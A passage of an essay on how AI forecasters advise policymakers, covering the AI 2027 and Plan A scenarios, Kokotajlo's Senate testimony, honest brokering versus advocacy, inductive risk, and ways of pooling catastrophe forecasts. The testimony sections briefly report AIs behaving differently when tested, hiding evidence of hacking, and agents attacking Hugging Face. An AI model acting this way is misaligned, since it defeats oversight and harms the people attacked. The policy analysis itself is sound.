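The comparison with a tornado is limited, because going down to the basement requires almost no sacrifice. Another reader of the 2023 essay thought AI was just as simple, because campaigners ask people only "not to kill literally everyone". Almost everybody shares that aim, but they can still disagree about how much to give up for a small reduction in the risk. The official who rated a law's drawbacks at 40 wanted to survive as much as the one who rated them at 10. A duty to warn therefore supports measures that require little sacrifice for the risk they remove, such as changing the default passwords at a water utility, much more strongly than it supports a halt in AI development.

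A forecaster who openly recommends a law leaves the decision to elected officials. A senator can listen to the recommendation, ask about its assumptions and vote against the law. Defenders of brokering would also object that a forecaster who recommends a costly law is making a judgment that belongs to those officials. That objection is stronger if the forecaster is the senator's only source of advice, or doesn't state the assumptions behind the recommendation.

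### From *AI 2027* to Plan A

The AI Futures Project went from forecasting to open advocacy in fifteen months. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI companies might automate their own research in 2027 and what could follow. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, using about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote an ending in which the race between companies continues, then added a more hopeful one in which it slows down. They said that their goal was predictive accuracy and that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation".

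AI 2027 was written by people who cared about policy. They hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards good futures, and one of them, Thomas Larsen, had founded the Center for AI Policy. The scenario did not tell readers which laws to pass, but it still reached millions of people, including the US vice president, JD Vance.

In July 2026 the team published a second scenario, Plan A. The launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this story superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down and it arrives in 2040 instead. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the four principles of the deal:

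- Governments buy time by prohibiting the rapid, automated improvement of AI by AI.
- Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project gains an overwhelming lead.
- Progress is reversible. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since it began, for example with a kill switch.

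Neither government trusts the other, so most of the plan's detail is about cheating. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed less to its successor, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture. They then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit. The team estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, which is one reason the plan lasts about a decade rather than fifty years.

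During that decade both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause once their systems are as able as the best human experts, and use them to research how to make more powerful AI safe. In this forecast, life still changes enormously. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a dividend from the AI economy supports the rest.

Kokotajlo has given several reasons for recommending a plan after publishing a forecast. On a podcast for Lawfare, he said that many ambitious plans for AI turn out not to work once somebody works through how events would unfold. He calls this test "scenario scrutiny", and it uses the same skills as forecasting. The reason Alexander remembers best is that Plan A should set a minimum standard, so that when a politician proposes something else for AI, voters can ask where it leads and whether the result would be as good.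 Alexander also cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.

Plan A recommends a policy, but much of it is a long conditional forecast. It assumes that the American government makes good choices, then tries to predict how everyone else would respond, including a Chinese government tempted to cheat. It also does part of an honest broker's job by comparing alternatives, in a flowchart of the policies that presidential candidates might debate in 2028.

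The authors have also supplied the kind of numbers officials need. They put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if they do, and thinks that under current conditions people are more likely than not to lose control of AI. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the plan would cut the risk by more than 35 percentage points.

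An official should not take that difference at face value, partly because losing control of AI and total catastrophe are not quite the same outcome. Governments able to negotiate and enforce such a deal would also probably be unusually competent, and might have handled AI better than average without it, so Plan A could look more helpful than it is. This is the reverse of the earlier licensing example, where a helpful law looked harmful because it tended to pass after bad news.

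Reactions were mixed. A Semafor writer said the plan read a bit like a fairy tale, with world leaders suddenly setting aside politics and greed, but he also found far more economic growth in it than he expected from people worried about AI. He reported that supporters of faster development had already dismissed the idea. On the AI Futures Project's own site, a reader praised the detail but thought the plan left out an obvious possibility, that the US government might take over the AI companies. By August, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thought serious American regulation should come first and would make a deal easier to get.

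A plain forecast of the arrival of superintelligence would not have drawn these objections. Committing to a plan gave critics something specific to improve. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he was aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that savvier people would turn it into something more compelling. He is an advocate in Pielke's sense, though less concerned with presentation than a campaigner would have been.

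### From a forecast to a request

Less than three months later Kokotajlo testified to the Senate. His five-minute talk mixed reports of recent events with four other kinds of statement:

| Kind of statement | Examples from the talk |
|---|---|
| Forecast | A chance of about 50% that companies automate AI research by the end of 2028; if they do, swarms of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face |
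| Causal claim | AIs that recognise a test will behave differently in it, so tests will soon reveal little about them; spending less computing power on research would slow the race to automate it |
| Value judgment | Computing power should go to useful products, safety research and lower prices, and less of it to the race |
| Recommendation | Much more transparency from AI companies; a cut in the share of computing power they spend on AI research; government intervention to slow the frontier |

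A senator could accept the 50% forecast and still reject the cut in computing power, because the argument from one to the other needs several more premises:

1. If companies automate AI research, people will probably not notice in time that the resulting systems have the wrong goals.
2. Companies that spend 10% of their computing power on research, not half, will take much longer to automate it.
3. Researchers and governments will use the extra time to make AI safer.
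4. Nobody else will automate AI research first and create the same danger.
5. The reduction in danger is worth what the delay costs, and no cheaper measure would achieve as much.

Kokotajlo spent most of his time on the first premise, arguing that AIs increasingly detect when people are testing them, that their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and that they are getting good enough at hacking to hide the evidence of what they have done. He asserted the second premise without giving a figure.

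A rough calculation suggests what the second might amount to. Suppose that a company's total computing power doubles every year. Cutting the research share from 50% to 10% divides the computing power available for research by five, and growth then takes this long to make up the loss:

log₂(50 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.3 years

If computing power doubled every year and alone determined when companies automate AI research, an immediate cut would move Kokotajlo's 50% date from the end of 2028 to the spring of 2031. The true delay would probably be shorter, because new ideas also drive progress and companies would drop their least useful experiments first. If computing power tripled every year instead, the delay would shrink to about a year and a half. Kokotajlo gave 20% as an example of a limit in his July interview with 80,000 Hours. On the original assumptions, that limit would delay research by about 1.3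 years, one year less than the stricter limit.

He said less about the other premises. Some of the computing power would go to safety research, which partly supports the third. He did not discuss China in the talk, but LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he thinks slowing American companies would also slow China. Kokotajlo had explained in July that Chinese developers largely build on American progress. Because this factual claim directly answers Senator Ernst's worry that China wouldn't pause, a broker would have wanted a second opinion on it.

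The fifth premise contains the value judgment that matters most. Kokotajlo said the cut would bring cheaper products for consumers and more computing power for safety, but he did not mention the possible downsides of slower AI research, such as later medical discoveries.

His other request needs much less support. He wanted companies to disclose, among other things, records of incidents and how they divide their computing power. METR could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on the premises. Disclosure would be useful to someone who thinks automated AI research has a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and even to someone who expects it to be harmless, because the records would help to show who is right. An advocate who separated the two requests would help officials see which one depends on the disputed forecast.

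### Whether modest proposals are honest

Kokotajlo asked the senators for far less than Plan A, and he did not mention a deal with China or a delay until 2040 in his talk. Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe wrote their essay about silences like this. They had met many people who wanted to stop work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can do. These people thought a halt was politically impossible, so to be taken seriously they argued for something milder and kept quiet about the rest.

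The essay calls this lying, a term it applies to "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever the speaker intends. Its main example is the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards or stop when its models reach specified levels of danger. According to the essay, many safety researchers praised these policies in public much more loudly than they admitted wanting a halt. Opponents of a halt could then tell officials that hardly any experts supported it.

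Suppose ten experts privately favour a halt, but nine publicly endorse only the company policies. An official who counts public statements will conclude that one expert in ten wants a halt, and will treat the idea as extreme. The nine will take the official's reaction as proof that they were right to keep quiet. Even if none of the nine said anything false, together they have misinformed the official about expert opinion, which is one of the things officials consult experts to learn.

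One critic in the comments pointed out that people often argue sincerely for their second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is honest as long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another critic, a campaigner for animals, argued that compromise and work inside the political system are often more effective, and doubted that other social movements would have made progress without them. A third wondered whether most of the silent experts wanted a halt at all. If they didn't, applying the essay's standard would mean accusing them of dishonesty when they only disagreed.

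The first reply seems right about individual proposals. The third identifies a gap in the evidence, since Leahy and Gabe relied on private conversations that nobody else can check. Neither reply defends an expert who dodges a direct question. One commenter cited a Senate hearing in May 2023 with Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. A senator brought up Altman's own description of superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence, but then asked about jobs, and Altman also talked about jobs. Another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, and Altman then said it was that his industry would cause significant harm to the world. The commenter considered this a lie of omission because Altman still had not mentioned extinction.

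The argument from effectiveness depends on guessing what is politically possible, and such guesses about AI have proved unreliable. In 2023, the experts who kept quiet thought a slowdown was politically impossible. By August 2026, according to Kokotajlo on the Lawfare podcast, about 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it. This change may have come from AI agents breaking into Hugging Face that summer rather than from experts' candour. But an expert who kept quiet for those three years would have protected a reputation for moderation that soon mattered less.

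Forecasters can also recommend modest measures while being open about their larger aim. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) did this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects very capable AI to escape human control. He outlined for senators what he thought guarding against that would ultimately require, then recommended a few smaller measures as steps toward it. A senator could support those measures while knowing what Bourgon hoped they would lead to.

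Kokotajlo also passes the minimum-wage test, because he had published Plan A and described his two requests to the Senate as immediate ones. But a senator who heard only the five-minute talk would not have known about the larger plan, and Kokotajlo could have mentioned it in one more sentence.

The argument from candour supports disclosing a policy view more clearly than it supports campaigning for one. A forecaster can tell officials which policy they favour and why, then spend the rest of the meeting on the other options. Epoch AI misleads nobody by declining to recommend policy, because it is open about doing so. The argument counts only against forecasters who conceal a policy view that affects their work. Whether disclosing such a view makes officials trust the forecaster less is a separate question.

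### Five witnesses who all wanted something

None of the five witnesses at the Senate hearing was an honest broker. Painter came closest to a science arbiter. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do, and he supplied many of them. According to Liu, he said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking skills, roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. But Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that he also called for companies to disclose more about their models and incidents.

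Hobbhahn, whose forecast was close to Kokotajlo's, said that leading companies could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude models now lead 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But he recommended different measures to the senators. He wanted the law to require independent evaluators with the same access as employees, along with better monitoring and AI reasoning that people can still read. He did not ask for a cut in computing power. Since the two forecasters had similar timelines, their advice differed because they disagreed about remedies or were willing to accept different downsides.

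Pielke's question about the nephew who works at McDonald's applies to Hobbhahn. His employer, Apollo Research, evaluates AI models and offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so a law that required evaluation and monitoring could bring it work. He may still be right, and he is unlikely to have gone into evaluation without believing in it. The senators knew where he worked, so they could take his interest into account.

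The other two witnesses relied much less on forecasts. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for serious harm caused by AI agents, so that developers would pay even if they had not been careless. Gaudette wanted better sharing of information about cyberattacks and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also describes the senators' own proposals. The chairman, Josh Hawley, was preparing a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design, and Richard Blumenthal promoted one to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Together, the witnesses and senators proposed a wide range of measures. Pielke accepts that a broker may be unnecessary when advocates cover all the choices, so it matters how well advocates can cover them.

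### When competing advocates do better than a neutral adviser

Alexander George, an American political scientist, argued in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) that presidents should hear advisers argue for different options before making up their minds. He had studied how presidents came to make bad decisions. Sometimes advisers settled their differences in private and brought the president a single recommendation, and sometimes nobody would argue for an unpopular option.

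George didn't expect this to work by itself. He thought the advocates needed roughly equal influence, information, staff and skill in argument, as well as time for a proper debate and a president who took part. He also wanted an official he called a custodian to manage the process. The custodian would help the weaker side, find someone to argue for any option that lacked an advocate, and generally stay out of the argument.

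The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole later gave a mathematical reason why opposed advocates can uncover more than a single neutral investigator would. In the model in *Advocates* (1999), a decision-maker can move policy in either of two directions or leave it alone. There may be a good case for each direction, and if both cases hold, they cancel out and policy should stay where it is. Finding out whether each case holds takes work, and the model assumes that investigators' rewards depend on the decision that follows, not directly on the evidence they find.

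Suppose that each search costs 1 unit and has a 50% chance of turning up a good case. A neutral investigator who earned a fee for leaving policy alone could collect it by doing nothing, so the fee has to depend on a change. If the investigator searches one side, the chance of a change is 50%. If the investigator searches both sides, policy changes only if exactly one search succeeds:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%

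The second search costs 1 unit and doesn't raise the chance of a fee, so no fee would make it worthwhile. An investigator who could stop partway would stop after finding one good case, because a second would cancel the first.

Now suppose there are two advocates, each of whom earns a fee only if policy moves their way. If one advocate searches, the other wins 25% of the time by searching too, and never wins otherwise. A fee slightly above 4 units therefore makes both search. The decision-maker hears both cases and pays about 2 units on average, which is what the two searches cost.

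AI forecasters' pay does not usually depend on what a government decides, but attention can create a similar incentive. A forecaster with a dramatic case for or against regulation is more likely to be heard than one who reports that the considerations roughly balance. The model does not apply where somebody rewards the evidence itself. Forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, and a salaried civil servant receives the same pay whatever the minister decides. But forecasts of what a law would do are hard to score, so the case for competing advocates is stronger for those forecasts than for questions a tournament can settle.

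Competition fails when the sides are unequal. Suppose that there is a good case on both sides, so policy should stay put. It will move in error if only one advocate finds their case:

| Chance that each advocate finds their case | Chance that policy wrongly moves |
|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 18% |
| 90% and 30% | 66% |
| 90% and no opposing advocate | 90% |

With equal resources, the two advocates usually correct each other. When one is much weaker, the decision-maker is wrong roughly two-thirds of the time, but may still feel well informed after hearing both.

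The Senate hearing was closer to the last row than its range of proposals suggests. The witnesses disagreed about remedies, but none represented an AI company or argued for faster development. Hawley invited Altman, who declined; OpenAI said the invitation arrived only on the Friday before the Wednesday hearing. Senators Ernst and Rick Scott warned about falling behind China, but no witness was there as a China expert to support or correct them.

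The companies made their case outside the hearing. The day before it, President Trump and the Speaker of the House met AI executives behind closed doors, and the executives signed voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI said it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Officials in Washington were therefore hearing from both sides, but often separately, so neither side could challenge the other. The United Nations consultation had the opposite imbalance, since forecasters of catastrophe seem hardly to have taken part.

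George's remedy would be a custodian who brings the two sides together and finds an expert for any position that lacks one. At the hearing, that job fell to the chairman, Hawley, who had announced his own liability bill the day before.

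## The case that no forecast is free of values

Brokers and advocates disagree about recommendations, but both tend to treat the forecast as neutral. The officials who rated a law's drawbacks at 10 and 40 accepted the same probabilities and differed only over how much the consequences mattered. Many philosophers of science doubt that facts and values can be separated this way. They think an expert makes value judgments in estimating a probability like 5%. If they are right, a broker's value judgments influence the decision even when the broker recommends nothing.

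### How much evidence is enough

Their main argument concerns inductive risk, the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim, which matters more when the error would cost more. The classic version comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He knew that values influence which problems scientists choose to study, but his opponents could reply that this choice comes before the science starts. He wanted to show that values enter the reasoning itself:

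1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should therefore demand much stronger evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

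The argument holds for forecasters who make flat statements. Someone who tells a minister that people will not lose control of AI before 2030 has decided that the chance of being wrong is small enough to ignore, and the minister might disagree. But most AI forecasters give probabilities instead of flat statements.

### Jeffrey's answer

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought all scientists should give probabilities. He imagined testing a sample from a batch of polio vaccine to estimate the probability that the whole batch is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to give it to children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will mislead one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for anyone with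 less at stake. The scientist should give both of them the same probability and let each decide.

The same reasoning applies to officials. Suppose that a precaution would remove a danger completely, and that avoiding the disaster is worth 1,000 units. The precaution is worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds its cost divided by 1,000:

Official who puts the cost at 10: 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%

Official who puts the cost at 40: 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

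A forecaster who believes the chance is 2% sides with the first official by calling the danger "serious" and with the second by calling it "negligible". Saying "2%" lets both officials apply their own thresholds.

When a question isn't yes-or-no, a forecaster can report a full distribution. For example, a forecaster can give a probability for each year in which companies might automate AI research. A minister and a student choosing a career may care about different years, but both can use the same forecast.

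### Whether a probability is also a judgment about error

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who announces a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it looks little like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

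Rudner's rejoinder is weak against a forecaster who reports a distribution. A forecast of 2% expresses how strongly the forecaster believes the event will happen, and it doesn't imply that 2% is the correct figure. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe, so they have no reason to shift the number towards the less harmful mistake.

Part of the rejoinder still holds, however. A forecaster can arrive at 2% after an afternoon or after a year, and the sensible time to stop depends on how much harm an error would do. Steele revives Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* on the ground that advisers also have to communicate their results. Suppose that a government's risk register offers only "low", "medium" and "high", with the first boundary at 2%. A forecaster who wavers between 1% and 3% must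 choose "low" or "medium", and it would be odd for them not to consider which mistake would be worse.

### Borderline tumours

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas points out that scientists can make mistakes when they choose a method, record data and interpret results, as well as when they reach a final verdict. Officials who receive only the final figure cannot see how the scientists handled the risk of error in those earlier steps.

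Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and examined their livers for tumours. Pathologists read the same slides again in 1980 and 1990, and the tumour counts differed each time. The paper industry had asked for the 1990 review, in which seven pathologists could not agree and decided by majority vote.

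A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as harmless makes dioxin look safer and may contribute to weak regulation that harms the public, while one who counts them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Concealing which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver. The interpretation of the results mattered even more. Countries that assumed dioxin is harmless below a certain dose permitted about 100 times as much in the environment as countries that assumed that no dose is safe. With only 50 rats in each group, the study could not have detected a 1% increase in cancer, so it couldn't settle which assumption was right.

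People who test AI systems also face borderline cases. Suppose an evaluator reads the records of an AI agent's work and classifies each false statement as deception or error. Counting the doubtful cases as deception makes the system look more dangerous and may lead to stricter rules. A forecast extrapolated from that count depends on the evaluator's choice, however carefully the forecaster reports a probability distribution.

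In principle, a probability distribution could include the uncertainty behind such choices. The pathologists could have marked a slide "60% likely to be malignant", and a statistician could have carried that uncertainty through to the result. But nobody has time to do this for every choice in a study, so someone has to decide which uncertainties are important enough to include.

Douglas holds that values may influence how much evidence a scientist demands but are not evidence themselves, so wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. She also accepts that values are irrelevant where an error would have no practical effect, as in some research on beams of atoms, and matter little where there is almost no chance of error. Forecasts of disaster from AI meet neither condition.

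The line Douglas draws may be hard to enforce. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, defends value-free science, which he says most people regard as obsolete. He argues that anyone who lets values influence the justification of hypotheses must also accept some of the biased practices behind unreliable research. An AI company's evaluator might sincerely believe that overregulation is worse than underregulation, and so demand overwhelming evidence before reporting a dangerous ability. The evaluator would be following Douglas's rule, but an outsider could not distinguish the result from bias in favour of the company.

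### Claims weak enough to be certain

The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks advisers can avoid most of these choices by making weaker claims. He wants them to do this because he believes elected institutions should set a society's goals, not a handful of experts. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, agrees that Rudner's and Douglas's argument would be strong if advisers had to give plain answers, but he argues that they can also give ranges or report what follows from each of several assumptions. An adviser using the dioxin study could present the results for all three readings of the slides. Betz wants advisers to keep weakening their claims until the claims are as secure as facts that officials already take for granted, such as that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic.

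Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells officials that she cannot attach probabilities to the effects of their options. She can say that certain outcomes of option A are possible, though there may be others, and that she can rule out certain outcomes of option B. The officials then decide how cautious to be. Betz goes further than Jeffrey, whose scientist always supplies a probability. His real-life model is the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process that scientists barely understand to one for which they can give a full distribution, and specifies what kind of statement to make in each. An AI forecaster who followed it might give a distribution for the length of task that AI can complete next year, but say only that a loss of control is possible. That would also suit people who doubt that a probability of AI catastrophe means anything.

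Douglas answered this in her later book, which Betz quotes: "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment". An adviser who reports a range has judged that the range is accurate enough. Betz replies that a weak enough claim leaves no doubt worth worrying about.

Betz seems right about very weak claims, but they are not much use. An official considering a law that costs 40 units learns almost nothing from hearing that disaster is possible. More informative claims are more likely to be wrong, so advisers deciding how much to claim have to consider what officials need and how an error would affect them. Advisers also can't vary assumptions they haven't noticed. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to find every uncertainty, and regards freedom from values as an ideal to approach. In practice this is close to the compromise Stamenkovic proposes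 in *Straightening the ‘Value-Laden Turn’* (2023). He wants scientists to minimise the influence of values on what they accept, without expecting to exclude it.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Hedging a forecast doesn't address the choice of question. A survey that asks about extinction but not about surveillance or lost jobs gives officials a number only for extinction, which makes that danger easier to put on an agenda than the others.

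The word "catastrophe" can also mean different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that p(doom), the usual shorthand for someone's estimate of existential risk from AI, can refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) quotes a question from a large survey of AI researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents had to decide for themselves what counted as similarly severe. Some people might welcome a comfortable life under the control of machines, which others would consider a catastrophe.

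Suppose that a forecaster holds the following beliefs, and that an official values the outcomes as shown:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 1,000 |
| Permanent disempowerment without extinction | 4% | 400 |
| Collapse of civilisation, then recovery | 5% | 100 |

Depending on the definition, the forecaster can truthfully put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 5% or 10%. The official's expected loss is the same whichever label the forecaster uses:

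0.01 × 1,000 + 0.04 × 400 + 0.05 × 100 = 31

An official who hears "10%" and imagines extinction will calculate an expected loss of 100, more than three times too high. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the rule that the expected loss from an event is its probability multiplied by the average loss if it happens. With the widest definition, the average loss is 310, not 1,000, so the expected loss is 31. The rule doesn't determine how bad each outcome is, and an official who thinks disempowerment is as bad as extinction would put the expected loss at 55. The forecaster can serve both officials by reporting the three probabilities separately.

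### Whose forecasts to pool, and how

Researchers who answered the survey that Kauk quotes gave probabilities ranging from 0% to 100%. Anyone who turns such answers into one figure has to choose a formula, and the choice can matter more than any new evidence. Take five forecasters who put the risk of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%:

- The mean, the sum divided by five, is about 17%.
- The median, the middle forecast, is 5%.
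- The geometric mean of odds is about 4.4%. To calculate it, convert each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root. This gives odds of 0.0457, and 0.0457 ÷ 1.0457 is about 4.4%.

If a law would halve the risk, and avoiding the disaster is worth 1,000 units, the law is worth about 86 units using the mean forecast, 25 using the median and 22 using the geometric mean of odds. An official who puts its drawbacks at 40 units should adopt it in the first case and reject it in the other two, even though the individual forecasts are the same in all three.

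The choice of forecasters matters as well:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Without the forecaster at 60% | 6.5% | 3% | 1.9% |
| Without the forecaster at 0.1% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 10.6% |
| Lowest forecast falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Highest forecast rises from 60% to 90% | 23.2% | 5% | 6.1% |

An organiser who leaves out one extreme forecaster can more than double the result or cut it by more than half, depending on the formula, and could defend either decision as a matter of expertise. The last two rows show that the mean barely changes when a sceptic's forecast drops from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, but the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. A single forecast of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. If one person says 0% and another says 100%, as in the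 researchers' survey, it is undefined until the organiser replaces those answers with less extreme ones.

Kauk put the survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than human experts do, but this may be because developers train them on much of the same text. If an organiser counted each model as a separate forecaster, the models would outweigh a human panel, even though their answers might be close to a single opinion.

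Choosing a formula is partly a factual matter. The mean makes sense if one of the five forecasters is right and nobody knows which. An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that new evidence that doubles every forecaster's odds also doubles the pooled odds, which is generally not true of the mean. For events that happen often, an organiser can check which formula has been most accurate, but there is no such record for catastrophes from AI. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and the choice of formula here looks like one of them.

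A forecaster who chooses the mean because missing a disaster would be worse than a false alarm inflates the probability and counts the disaster's severity twice, since the official already accounts for it when multiplying by 1,000. It is better to publish all five forecasts with the results of several formulas. This is Betz's method, and it works well here because five numbers fit on one line.

### Criticisms of Pielke's scheme

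If forecasts contain choices like these, a broker who compares policies neutrally may still have started from numbers that favour one side. The reviewer of Pielke's book in American Scientist raised this as the most fundamental objection to it. The reviewer wrote that collecting and organising information involves values, and that the public should be able to hold experts to account for that too. In the reviewer's view, experts would do best as honest brokers of "scientific alternatives" who disclose the limits of what they know. For an AI forecaster, this would mean setting out rival definitions and pooling formulas as well as rival laws.

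Pielke can accept much of this, because his honest broker belongs to the "stakeholder model", in which science involves values. But his analogy of a restaurant guide covers only the comparison of options. He says less about who assessed those options and what standards they used.

The same reviewer denied that more options are always better. In 1984, Britain's Warnock Commission proposed allowing experiments on human embryos only up to 14 days old. This narrowed the choice to a single boundary, and the reviewer credited it with calming a dispute over values that might otherwise have paralysed policy. The reviewer also argued that new knowledge can move a question from abortion politics to tornado politics. If so, a reliable test for whether an AI system is safe might do the same for much of the dispute over how fast to build more powerful ones.

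Bruce Smith, who reviewed the book for Issues in Science and Technology, doubted that anyone could apply its categories to a real case. He asked whether the IPCC was an adviser, a broker that had slipped into stealth advocacy, or all of these in different parts of its work. AI forecasters are also hard to classify. Epoch AI's advice on compute thresholds, for example, falls somewhere between a science arbiter's and a broker's. Smith called the honest broker, with no interests, agenda or prior values, "a unicorn". When he asked the senior Republican and Democratic staff of a congressional science committee whom they consulted most on science, both named their favourite lobbyist, because lobbyists answered quickly, presented both sides and would lose their reputations if they gave false information.

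Pielke partly allowed for this by calling the roles ideal types and by looking for brokers mainly among institutions. Adler quotes his hope for "institutional commitments to expanding or clarifying the scope of choice". A committee whose members have different values doesn't need any member to be free of values. Smith noticed this remedy and pointed out that the IPCC is already a broad committee. If Pielke is right that the IPCC practised stealth advocacy, a varied membership is not enough to prevent it.

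Adler adds that experts are not solely to blame when politics enters their findings, because some laws make it almost inevitable. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers health, it has to regulate, even if the measures the law requires are poorly suited to the problem. This gives opponents of regulation a strong incentive to attack the finding. Abaluck's proposal, in which a high enough forecast risk of disaster triggers a pause in AI development, would create the same incentive. Companies and campaigners would fight over the definition of disaster and the formula for pooling forecasts, because those would determine whether the pause went ahead.

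The list of options is also a problem, because nobody can list every possible law the way a guide can list every restaurant in a town. A licensing bill with eight features, each of which could take three forms, has 6,561 versions, and a broker might have time to compare five. E. E. Schattschneider, after whom Pielke names the broker's view of democracy, wrote in 1960 that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." A broker who compares five kinds of licence and omits a ban has narrowed the debate as effectively as an advocate, and less visibly. Pielke's definition partly allows for this, since the broker has only to expand "or at least clarify" the choice, not list every option. But it does not settle who decides which options to leave out.

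### Declaring the values behind a forecast

Rudner's own remedy was candour. He thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make, since ignoring those judgments only leaves them to habit or chance. An AI forecaster could do this in a short note:

> We asked about events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, so our figure leaves out disempowerment without mass death. We invited five people who have published on AI risk, so we probably left out many who think the risk is too small to study. We report the median, 5%, rather than the mean, 17%. All five forecasts are below.

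The last three sentences are the most useful, because a reader who disagrees with the choice of formula can undo it. The sentence about invitations is honest but less useful, because nobody can calculate what the missing people would have said. Forecasters also can't declare values they don't know they have.

Dotson's alternative to brokering also has experts declare a side. He takes it from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that no analyst has the time, information or neutrality to identify the public interest. Lindblom wanted "thoughtful partisans", who admit that their work serves particular groups and use it to find steps that opponents could also accept. Dotson's example is a Massachusetts institute whose scientists help companies replace toxic chemicals with affordable, safer ones, without first settling how dangerous each chemical is. A forecaster who wants AI development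 to slow down could similarly help companies design cheap monitoring, which would be worth having whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Dotson admits that this approach tends to produce gradual change. It has little to offer someone who thinks that only a halt would be enough.

### Advisers as mapmakers

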